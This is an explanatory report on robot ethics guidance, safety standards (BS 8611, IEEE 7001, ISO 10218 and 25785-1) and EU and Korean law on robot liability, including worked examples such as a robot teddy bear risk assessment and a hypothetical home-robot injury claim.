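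Fiction can also help with teaching. Robin Murphy, who rewrote Asimov's laws with David Woods, uses science fiction to explain real robots. In a passage quoted in Texas A&M Engineering's *Bringing fact to fantasy* (2019), Murphy tells readers to discard the idea that a robot will master a new task overnight. *Postphenomenological Study* describes a 2025 experiment in which 30 engineering students discussed science fiction before an assembly task where an AI prodded them to work faster. The aim was for them to notice how the prodding affected them.

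People who aren't engineers can also write the stories themselves. For *Imagining human–robot encounters*, participants wrote 158 stories about meeting a robot at a youth centre. In the happy ones, the robot's good manners made up for its technical limits. In the unhappy ones, the robot was often rude or didn't respond when someone spoke to it, which are both problems a designer can address.

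## From ethical guidance to safety standards, 2016 to 2026

A robot that ignores visitors or frightens patients can pass every test in a safety standard as long as it injures nobody. BSI published BS 8611 in 2016 to help designers look for such problems before a robot goes on sale, and revised it in 2023. It is only guidance, so designers can apply it poorly or ignore it. Over the same decade, the IEEE and ISO worked on standards with verifiable requirements. Some of these requirements were very hard to write, including the one for how a walking robot should stop.

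### How BS 8611 extends a risk assessment

Safety engineers assess risk by listing what could hurt someone, judging how likely and how serious each harm is, and deciding how to reduce it. BS 8611 keeps these steps but widens the meaning of harm. According to Winfield and Winkle's *RoboTed* (2020), the standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

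An ordinary assessment of the robot that lifts patients out of bed would cover the risk of an arm slipping, while an ethical assessment would also cover a patient's dread of every lift, even if the arm never slips. Under the guide, physical dangers are ethical hazards too, because they cause fear and stress.

The 2016 edition covers 20 hazards, which Winfield lists under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal ones include deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. For each hazard, a table gives the risk, ways to reduce it and to check that the reduction worked.

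One of the less obvious hazards is a robot that trusts the wrong person. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account on a trade website, reproduces the standard's entry on this hazard, which gives the risk as malign or inadequate human control. The remedy is to give the robot a model of appropriate control and a safe state it can reach. Designers check this by verifying the software and consulting experts. A lifting robot built this way might refuse a confused visitor's order to pick up a patient.

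The guide also sets the benchmark that a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a person doing the same thing. This is much easier to apply to falls, which a care home can count with and without the robot, than to deception, because hardly any care home records how often its nurses lie to comfort residents.

According to the same account, the foreword rules out any claim of compliance with BS 8611. A certifier needs a requirement that a product either meets or fails, but the guide recommends a process, and two careful teams could follow it and still disagree. One might remove the lifting robot's camera to protect the patient's privacy, while the other might keep it so that a nurse could see if the patient fell. The guide's drafters acknowledged that a precise ethical specification may be difficult to obtain, and that tests of a robot's ethics could give different results with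 different users.

BSI's *BS 8611:2023* is still guidance. It describes the revision as a way to help users better identify ethical risks, and its scope now refers to the robot's whole life cycle.

### A risk assessment for a robot teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on an imaginary toy called RoboTed, a simpler version of the bear in the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings and crawls. It has cameras for eyes and sends speech over the internet to a chatbot. Parents can also use it to mind a child remotely by watching, listening and speaking through it.

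The table gives ten of the hazards they found.

| Hazard | What could happen | Rating | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | Medium | Make it crawl audibly |
| Battery | It overheats or catches fire | Medium | Avoid lithium-ion batteries |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects the family | Medium | Have the bear say it needs to sleep |
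| Deception | The child thinks the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid phrases such as "I like you" |
| Child's misplaced trust | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices |
| Parents' misplaced trust | They rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minder function |
| Uncanny appearance | The child finds the bear creepy | Low | Use a cartoon voice; test with children |
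| Weak security | A hacker takes over the cameras and controls | High | Strong encryption and passwords |
| Stolen data | Someone gets hold of recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data straight after use |
| No data log | Nobody can find out why an accident happened | High | Build in a secure recorder |

Removing the child-minder function is the most drastic remedy and also the most efficient, because a child whose parents can't listen through the bear no longer has to wonder whether they are listening. The function could easily have stayed after a safety assessment limited to injuries from the bear itself.

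Some of the remedies conflict. A bear that says it needs to sleep will limit playing time, but it also suggests that it gets tired, which is close to the deception that another remedy tries to prevent. A bear that announced the end of playtime would avoid this conflict, which Winfield and Winkle don't discuss. They do deal with the tension between deleting data and recording it, by keeping only the last few hours of the log and storing it inside the bear.

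The ratings are the weakest part. Winfield and Winkle introduce them as judgments of how likely a risk is, although BS 8611's definition of ethical risk also includes severity. Tripping over a toy and a battery fire are both rated "medium", which is little help to a designer deciding which to fix first. Psychological hazards such as misplaced trust have no agreed measures, so Winfield and Winkle advise designers to consult psychologists and a wide range of users instead of relying on their own judgment. They also found several hazards that BS 8611 had missed, including weak security, the lack of a data log and parts that nobody can repair.

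Winfield, van Maris and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* with a toy already on sale. Purrble is a plush animal with an anxious "heartbeat" that slows when a child strokes it, which is meant to calm the child too. A simple counter inside might add one point for a stroke and subtract 20 if someone turns the toy upside down. The toy has no camera or internet connection, so the team found no privacy risks. But they rated dependency as a medium risk, because a child who relied on Purrble could become more anxious when its batteries ran out.

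Several of Purrble's risks are indirect. For example, classmates might bully a child because they see the toy as a sign of mental illness. The team credits its mix of psychologists, ethicists and roboticists with finding these risks, and says they would be hard to identify from BS 8611 alone. A small toy company might not have such a team. The researchers also acknowledge that it is unclear whether a company that adopted all the remedies could still make an adequate profit.

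### How IEEE 7001 makes transparency testable

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) report in *IEEE P7001* that 73 of the 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in one survey included transparency. The guidelines defined it differently and often vaguely. The working group for P7001, which became the standard IEEE 7001 in 2021, had to turn the idea into something an assessor could look for.

The group wrote a separate scale for each of its five sets of people, from users and the public to accident investigators and lawyers. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and each level describes a feature that is either demonstrably present or not. Here are shortened versions of two of the scales as they apply to robots.

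| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the scene around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | The robot answers "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
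| 4 | The robot answers "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

An assessor can stop a lifting robot mid-lift, ask it why it stopped and check whether it answers, but can't measure whether the robot is "transparent".

The group also assessed RoboTed, assuming that its makers had added the recorder. The bear reaches level 2 for users, because it has an interactive guide, and level 1 for the public, because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for lawyers because somebody has done an ethical risk assessment that a court could read. BS 8611 can't be a basis for certification. IEEE 7001 can require evidence that a maker carried out the kind of assessment BS 8611 describes, but this evidence doesn't show that the assessment was good.

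A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a robot could qualify with only an adequate manual. Winfield and colleagues recognise that a claim of compliance alone would therefore mislead people, and want makers to report the level for every group. They recommend using an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a robot needs. For an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, they ask for a log of high-level decisions but not spoken explanations, because warning lights and sounds can indicate the few things it does.

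Explanations at the higher levels are hard to verify. The standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the robot's actions. A robot with a language model could give a plausible answer to almost any question, so an assessor would have to compare the answer with the log. Accurate explanations can also do harm, because some research has found that explanations make people overconfident in a system.

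### What the ISO robot standards cover

IEEE 7001 applies to any autonomous system, including a chatbot. ISO's safety standards are narrower, and which one applies depends largely on where the robot operates.

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its first part is for manufacturers and its second is for the integrators who install robots in factories, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). The division makes sense because the danger of a robot arm depends on the tool the integrator attaches, such as a sponge or a saw. The 2025 edition took nearly eight years and was the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). It incorporated the previously separate rules for robots that work alongside people, and added cybersecurity requirements and new classes of robot with their own test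 methods, according to The Robot Report.

An inspector can check many of the standard's provisions in minutes. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* gives the example of an operating-mode switch that staff can lock in each position with a key. A technician working beside a slow-moving arm can then be sure that nobody will set it to full speed. The standard doesn't apply to military, police, medical, service or consumer robots, so it doesn't cover most of the robots that worry ethicists.

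ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and the hazards it lists include wrong autonomous decisions and people not noticing the robot. The standard excludes toys, as *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes, so RoboTed would need to meet a toy standard instead. The planned replacement for ISO 13482 will also cover service robots in professional and commercial use.

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 was written for balancing robots. According to a 2025 proposal summarised in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, ISO 13482 does not cover factories, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO approved work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025.

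The drafters first had to decide which robots the standard should cover. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, because the machines vary in their arms, legs and wheels. The committee avoided the argument by covering any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which an engineer can test without deciding how human the robot looks.

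The status of the five documents is as follows.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Ethical risks of robots | Guidance, revised in 2023 |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published in 2021 |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | New editions published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | 2014 edition; final draft of the replacement still awaiting approval in June 2026 |
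| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft under consultation in June 2026; publication planned for about May 2028 |

### Why switching off a walking robot makes it fall

When someone presses the emergency stop button on a factory arm bolted to the floor, the motors lose power and brakes hold the arm in place. Engineers call an immediate power cut a Category 0 stop. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the same stop would make a walking humanoid fall, which could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

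Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from an IEEE study group, explain that a humanoid frozen mid-movement is generally unstable. The humanoids in the database they used average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If one that size toppled like a rigid pole with its weight spread evenly, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A limp robot would crumple and land more slowly, but it could still trap a toddler.

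Many safety standards also require that stopping a machine not create new hazards. The rules for factory arms are based on the assumption that a machine is safest when it does nothing, but a humanoid has to keep working to stay upright. It may need to take another step or swing an arm to reach a stable position, and either movement could hit someone.

Engineers have several alternatives, each with a drawback. The robot could keep its power on while it finishes the step and kneels. This requires working sensors, software and motors, and people often press emergency buttons because one of these has failed. The robot could try to fall away from people, but it would have to know where they were, and in a crowd there may be no safe direction.

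The remaining option is to keep people at a distance. Prather and Keller give the example of a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for how it is moving. The zone also has to allow for stopping distance. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the manual for a legged robot, tells users to allow about a metre on flat ground. A 163-centimetre humanoid that travelled one metre while stopping and then toppled could reach 2.63 metres from where it started. A circle of that radius would take up about 22 square metres of empty floor.

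Warehouses can keep people and robots apart. OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO* quotes Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, as saying that all humanoids had to work in cells that keep people away. But a humanoid has to touch a patient to lift them out of bed, so it can't stay 2.6 metres away. Prather and Keller note that the existing rules for robots that work alongside people don't cover holding a person.

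Balance is also hard to measure by the usual method. Engineers rate safety systems by how often their parts fail dangerously, for example less than once in a million hours. But a humanoid can fall while every part is working, because somebody bumped into it hard. Suppose a robot recovers from 999 stumbles in 1,000. If it stumbles twice an hour in a crowded warehouse, it will fall about once every 500 hours. If it stumbles once every 50 hours on a smooth, empty floor, it will fall about once every 50,000 hours. A single failure rate for the robot would mean little unless the maker also specified the floor and the people on it.

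Prather and Keller recommend an approach from driverless cars, in which engineers check whether the intended behaviour is good enough as well as whether parts might break. They also propose tests in which someone pushes the robot, loads it unevenly or makes it walk on slopes. When they wrote, no published standard included test methods specifically for humanoids. They admit that nobody has proved that robots which do well in such tests will do well at work.

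ISO 25785-1 will leave gaps even when it is finished. According to ISO, it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it omits robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, although these can also fall. For robots outside industry, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition relies on stability tests for wheelchairs.

### Who writes the standards and who can read them

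More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on ISO 25785-1, and they held their first three meetings in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. A robot maker can afford to send an engineer to all three, but a care worker or a patients' group probably can't afford the travel.

Agility Robotics is leading the work, according to Stacker. The company knows better than most how a two-legged robot falls, but it would also benefit from requirements that suited its robot, Digit, and were expensive for its rivals to meet. The published scope at least doesn't favour two-legged robots over those with four legs or wheels.

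Franklin answers that ISO's process is open and rests on consensus among the interests concerned. BSI did invite comments on the original proposal until 12 April 2025 and passed them to the British robotics committee. But people can comment only if they know a proposal exists, and robot makers are more likely to be watching for one. BS 8611 had a broader group of authors, including ethicists, philosophers and users as well as scientists, according to AI Standards Hub's *BS 8611:2016* (2016).

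Reading a finished standard usually costs money. ISO (2025) charges 227 Swiss francs for the second part of ISO 10218, and DIN, Germany's national standards body, lists the first part from €259.90 (*ISO 10218-1*, 2025). A manufacturer can easily afford this, but an injured worker who wants to know whether a robot met the standard may have to buy both parts. Sales help fund the standards bodies' work, which is a reasonable argument for charging companies but a weaker one for charging the public to read ethical guidance about robots in their homes.

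### Robots that change after the test

Two lifting robots that leave the factory identical may learn to behave differently in different care homes. If one learns to lift faster because the staff there are always in a hurry, its original test results no longer apply. BS 8611 recommends that designers and operators have a way to identify such changes in each robot.

They then have to decide what to do about the changes. Retesting after every one would be expensive, and forbidding the robot to learn would make it less useful. A compromise is to let it learn within limits enforced by a separate system that doesn't change. BS 8611 describes an independent monitor of this kind, similar to the ethical layer that Vanderelst and Winfield built. It also suggests running several monitors, for example one for privacy and one for the environment, but somebody would have to decide which takes priority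 when they conflict.

Standards change slowly. ISO reviews them at least every five years, and Franklin calls the three-year schedule for ISO 25785-1 fast. A robot's software can change many times in that period. Requirements about results suit changing software better than requirements about design, because a limit on how hard an arm may press still applies after an update, although someone has to measure the arm again.

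### Evidence that anyone uses them

Companies can document their compliance with the industrial safety standard. In February 2026 Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified its robot arm to ISO 10218-1. Customers can ask to see the certificate and competitors can question it.

The ethical standards leave much less evidence of their use. BS 8611 produces no certificates to count, and the clearest examples of its use are the assessments of RoboTed and Purrble. Winfield, who joined the BSI working group in 2011, took part in both. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which researchers used IEEE 7001 to design what a robot told people about itself. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) reports that methods for auditing robots are still limited compared with those for AI software, though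 members of the public in the study wanted extensive testing.

None of these sources shows a company changing a product because of an ethical standard. Some companies may have done so privately, since they are not required to publish their assessments. Winfield has urged them to publish, which would help show whether any have made such changes.

Franklin argues that even voluntary standards bind companies, because a firm has little choice once its customers or regulators demand certification. Agility is also developing a certification scheme for insurers, who want to know what risks they are covering. Both pressures should work well when a robot could fall and break someone's leg, since that leads to a claim, but they are likely to work less well when a child could grow too attached to a robot teddy bear. Winfield has said that standards need "teeth", meaning the kind of regulation that has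 made airliners safe.

### China's proposal for a compulsory ethics standard

On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry said it would seek public comment on a plan for a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Under the plan, robots would have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they were switched on. Users would have to confirm any intimate contact in advance and could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. The standard would also limit emotional companionship and forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence.

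The robot makers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the proposal, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*. Their involvement raises the same concern as Agility's role at ISO, although a limit on companionship could reduce their sales.

Several of these hazards also appear in the assessments of RoboTed and Purrble, but a mandatory standard would make the remedies compulsory. It would also have to settle disagreements that a guide can leave to each designer. The British group behind the principles of robotics chose not to ban robot pets, and a lonely buyer may want the robot only for companionship.

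A laboratory could check the one-touch switch in a few minutes, but to enforce the ban on encouraging dependence, the ministry would have to decide how much attachment is too much. The team that assessed Purrble found no agreed way to measure it.

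## Legislation and liability for robots, 2017 to 2026

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law on who should pay when a robot causes damage. Most of its proposals drew little attention. The exception was a suggestion that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The European Union never adopted this idea. Instead, it rewrote its general laws on machinery and defective products and added a law on AI, all three of which put the duties on people and companies.

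### What the Parliament proposed

The resolution begins by citing Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots as examples of an old fantasy about intelligent machines. A footnote quotes Asimov's Three Laws and the Zeroth Law, and misdates "Runaround" to 1943 (it was published in 1942). The Parliament treated the laws as directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots, rather than at the robots, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code".

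The resolution makes no further use of the laws, and its practical proposals are closer to the British principles of robotics:

- an EU-wide register of advanced robots, perhaps run by a new European agency
- a "black box" in advanced robots that records what they did and the logic behind their decisions
- compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund to pay victims when no insurance applies
- a charter with a voluntary code for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users

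Nobody would issue or revoke the licences. The designers' licence is a list of recommendations, such as fitting kill switches and making sure people can recognise robots as robots. The users' licence is stricter in places, and forbids them to turn a robot into a weapon.

### The argument over electronic persons

The Parliament was worried about robots that learn. A lifting robot in a care home, for example, might learn a dangerous habit and drop a patient. The maker might blame the way the staff trained it, the staff might blame the maker, and the programmer might say that nobody could have predicted it. The Parliament argued in its resolution that the traditional rules might then not identify anyone who had to pay. If the robot were an electronic person, the patient could claim against the robot itself.

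A robot has no money to pay compensation, so someone else would have to provide it. The resolution suggested a fund that makers, programmers, owners or users could pay into in return for limited liability. A registration number would let anyone look up a robot's fund. Suppose a home robot's fund covers property damage up to €20,000, and the robot starts a fire that does €50,000 of damage to a neighbour's flat. The neighbour might get €20,000 quickly, without having to show who was at fault, but would lose the other €30,000. The Parliament didn't want injury claims restricted just because a robot had caused the injury, so if the robot broke someone's hip, somebody would still have to pay whatever the fund didn't cover.

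The Parliament asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" the new status, as one of several options and "in the long run". In the same resolution, it noted that for the present a human, not a robot, must be responsible.

Many experts still thought legal personality for robots was dangerous. In early 2018 the Commission was drafting a strategy on AI and robotics, and Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, feared that the strategy would include it. She wrote an open letter to the Commission, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), and told colleagues in a message published by SIDO Lyon (2018) that she had modelled it on an open letter by Elon Musk. MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reported more than 150 signatories from 14 EU countries, while UP' Magazine reported 220.

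The signatories thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and Euronews (2018) quotes them blaming a perception of robots "distorted by science fiction". They also argued that manufacturers would escape responsibility. They wrote that a company can be a legal person because human beings represent and direct it, and that a robot has no human beings in that role.

The complaint about science fiction is the weakest of these. The resolution does open with Frankenstein, but its argument about liability depends only on there being machines that learn things their makers didn't foresee, and such machines exist. The comparison with companies is a better objection. A defender could answer that the people who paid into the fund stand behind the robot, but if those people exist and have money, the law can make them pay directly. Cars have had compulsory insurance for decades without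 being legal persons. The resolution lists insurance and funds as separate options, and once a legislature has adopted those, it is hard to see what electronic personality would add for the victim.

The Commission didn't have to legislate, but it had to give reasons if it refused, as EUbusiness explained at the time. In March 2018 it invited applications for an expert group to draft ethical guidelines for AI (European Commission, 2018). Its April strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (European Commission, 2018), did not propose electronic persons. It is hard to know how much the letter influenced this. In 2019 a separate expert group advising the Commission on liability found no need to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for the harm. The Parliament itself took the same view in October 2020.

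### What the EU enacted instead

Three laws now matter most to a robot maker that sells in Europe.

| | Machinery Regulation (2023) | AI Act (2024) | Revised Product Liability Directive (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Makers, importers, distributors, and businesses that substantially modify a machine | Providers of AI systems, organisations that use them, importers and distributors | Makers of products, parts and software; importers and some others if the maker is outside the EU |
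| What a robot maker must do | Assess the risks, meet the safety requirements, keep records | For high-risk AI: manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight | Compensate people whom a defect injures |
| Who checks | Usually the maker; an outside body for some machines; national authorities | The maker or an outside body; authorities | A court, after the injury |
| Penalty or remedy | Withdrawal, recall, and penalties that each country sets | For breaches of the high-risk duties, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | Compensation, with no overall cap |
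| Applies | From 20 January 2027 | In stages, from February 2025 to August 2028 | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

In July 2026 the EU removed machinery from the scope of most of the AI Act, so the Act matters less for most robots than the table suggests.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the machinery directive of 2006. A maker must assess the risks of a machine over its whole life and design it to meet a long annex of safety requirements. It must then draw up a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark, and keep the technical file for at least ten years. If it has reason to believe a machine on the market doesn't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine, and tell the authorities at once if anyone is in danger.

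Several of the requirements fit robots closely, and some turn suggestions from guides such as BS 8611 and IEEE 7001 into law. They cover machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which change how they act after they leave the factory:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must record the safety-related decisions of its software, and the record must last for a year.
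- Nobody, including the machine, may change its settings while it learns if the change could create a hazard.
- Where relevant, it must tell operators what it is going to do and why.

On any machine, an emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". This is hard to achieve on a walking humanoid, which falls over when it loses power. The regulation exempts machines that an emergency stop wouldn't make safer. Where nobody yet knows how to meet a requirement in full, the maker must come as close as it can. A humanoid maker will probably rely on both provisions until ISO 25785-1 is finished.

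Most makers check their own machines. An outside body has to be involved if machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when someone comes near. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". If the term excludes neural networks that the maker trained once and then froze, many robots that depend on machine learning to detect people will reach the market checked only by their makers.

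The regulation excludes machines designed for the military or police, so it wouldn't apply to San Francisco's armed robots or Langford's guard. It also excludes household appliances covered by other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment, almost certainly including robot vacuum cleaners. A home robot with an arm is harder to classify, but general consumer safety law would cover it if the Machinery Regulation didn't.

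### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, AI in a product is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it.

These duties were due to apply to products from August 2027. Because the national authorities and the standards explaining how to comply were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the date to 2 August 2028. It also moved the date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that recognise emotions, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

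The same amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standards work, the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The argument for it is that a manufacturer would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws for the same robot arm. A drawback is that the replacement requirements are not yet available. Penalties will also differ between countries, because the AI Act's fines won't apply to this kind of AI.

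The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. Its preamble excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance, but the definition itself still includes any component whose failure endangers people. This leaves some doubt about the software that plans a home robot's route, which is there for convenience but may drive the robot into someone's legs if it fails.

Other parts of the AI Act still apply to robots. Toys and medical devices stay under its high-risk rules, so those rules could cover a lifting robot sold as a medical device. A companion robot could also be high-risk if it reads emotions from a child's face. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that exploits people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 robots that talk have had to let people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The British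 group had asked for much the same in 2011.

### The standards are late

European machinery law depends on harmonised standards, which makers can follow to be presumed compliant. Parts of this system are still missing six weeks before the Machinery Regulation applies.

The Commission wants to carry over the vast majority of the standards cited under the old directive, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report from the construction equipment industry body CECE. But in April 2026 the draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, recorded that the first decision to cite standards under the new regulation was still to come. After the July amendment, the French occupational safety body EUROGIP noted that the regulation had no harmonised standards on AI yet. For now, makers may use standards written for the AI Act, which are also delayed. The Commission's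 guide to the regulation was due in the last quarter of 2026, and the consultancy IBF Solutions reports that draft chapters dated 18 October are available.

In January 2026 industry groups asked for a delay to the rules on protecting software from tampering. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the relevant standards would not arrive until late in the year, leaving too little time to use them. The July amendment didn't change the starting date.

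Without a standard, a maker must work out for itself how to meet the safety requirements. A large company can pay engineers and lawyers to do this, but a start-up with one robot may have to guess. An inspector also has no agreed test to show that a robot fails the requirements.

### Who pays for an injury

An injured person can seek compensation under product liability law, which the EU first harmonised in 1985, but not under the Machinery Regulation or the AI Act. Under the 1985 directive, a victim must prove the damage, a defect in the product, and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. The European Parliament complained in its 2017 resolution that this could be very hard to prove with a robot that learns.

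The revised directive keeps those three elements and makes them easier to prove. It counts software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose that evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury
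- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

A court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. In principle, a family could claim for a child who became ill through dependence on a robot teddy bear. They would need a diagnosis and a defect in the toy, and being very lovable may not count as a defect.

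In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as a claim against a care home that used a robot carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

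Victims of careless users therefore depend on national law, which varies across 27 countries. People injured by robots lose something, but fairly little, because most robot injuries are physical and product liability covers those if the robot was defective. People unfairly rejected by a hiring program lose more, because the revised directive doesn't cover discrimination.

### One accident

Suppose a family buys a wheeled home robot with an arm in March 2027. It fetches drinks and uses a camera and a neural network to avoid people. In June 2028 the maker sends an overnight update that makes the robot move faster. The next evening the robot fails to detect a visitor bending down to tie her shoe, knocks her over and breaks her hip.

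The visitor didn't buy the robot and has no contract with anyone, but under product liability she can still claim against the maker. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer. She doesn't have to find out which programmer made the mistake.

She can easily prove that her hip was broken, but to prove the defect she has to show that the robot wasn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. If the arm had swung wildly, a court could presume a defect from the obvious malfunction. A failure to notice someone in an unusual position is less clear, because the maker may argue that no detector is perfect. She would want the test results for the old and new software. If they showed that the old version missed a crouching person once in 10,000 encounters and the new one once in 500, that twentyfold increase would be strong evidence that the update made the robot defective.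 If the maker refused to hand over the tests, the court would presume the defect.

Under the 1985 directive, the maker could have argued that the robot was sound when it left the factory. The revised directive removes this defence for updates under the maker's control. The maker could still argue that the visitor was partly to blame or, in countries that allow it, that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The second argument would be difficult for a company whose own tests had found the defect.

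The answer changes with the cause.

| What went wrong | Whom she would claim against | What she would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The update made the robot worse at noticing people | The maker | Defect, injury and the link between them |
| The maker never sent an update needed to keep the robot safe | The maker | The same; the missing update can be the defect |
| A hacker took over the robot through weak security | The maker, and the hacker if anyone can find them | That the security was defective |
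| The owner installed unofficial software to make it faster | The owner | Usually carelessness, under national law |
| The owner ignored a warning to keep the robot away from guests | The owner | Usually carelessness, under national law |

The visitor should act quickly, because she generally has three years to sue but the Machinery Regulation requires the record of the robot's safety decisions to be kept for only one. Since the regulation requires the record solely to let national authorities check compliance, she would have to ask a court to order its disclosure. If the robot counts as a household appliance, the regulation doesn't require a record at all.

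The authorities could also demand the maker's technical file and, if the update had made the robot unsafe, order a recall. The maker's own update probably wouldn't be a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation, which reserves the term for changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan. But the maker must still make sure its robots comply. Action by the authorities wouldn't pay the visitor's hospital bill, but an official finding that the robot broke a safety rule could help her prove the defect.

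If the family had bought the same robot in November 2026, the 1985 directive would apply to it. The visitor couldn't rely on the new presumptions, and the maker could argue that the defect didn't exist when the robot went on sale. The visitor's lawyer might reply that the update was itself a product, supplied after the new rules began to apply. Courts haven't yet had a chance to rule on that argument.

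### South Korea's delivery robots

South Korea has a law specifically about robots, the Act on intelligent robots, which also provides for the country's ethics charter. Its most practical provisions cover robots' use of pavements. Korean traffic law used to treat a delivery robot as a vehicle, so it couldn't use the pavement without special permission. An amendment to the Act that took effect in November 2023 created a category of "outdoor mobile robots", which may use pavements once they have passed a safety certification. They may weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour. The businesses that run them must carry insurance.

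A matching change to the Road Traffic Act counts these robots as pedestrians. The law treats a robot like a person only in deciding where it may travel, and the robot acquires no rights or debts. The human operator has to make sure that it obeys the signals. Several American states have passed similar laws for delivery robots, beginning with Virginia in 2017.

China's ethics standard for humanoids is still a proposal, but it would regulate much more of a robot's behavior, including by limiting emotional companionship.

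### Robot law or product law

The Korean amendment shows where a robot-specific law is useful. The old traffic rules had put delivery robots in the wrong category. Fixing this took a short law with a clear boundary, because better engineering could not have changed the robots' legal category. The law's weight and speed limits are also easy to check.

A general law on robots would be much harder to write. The Parliament's 2017 definition of a smart robot covered autonomy, learning, a physical body, adaptation and the absence of life, with learning optional. Any such definition gives makers a reason to build something just outside it. Product liability law applies to a lifting robot whether it moves by itself or a nurse steers it, so a court doesn't have to decide whether it counts as a robot. The same law also covers the software, the battery and translation errors in the manual.

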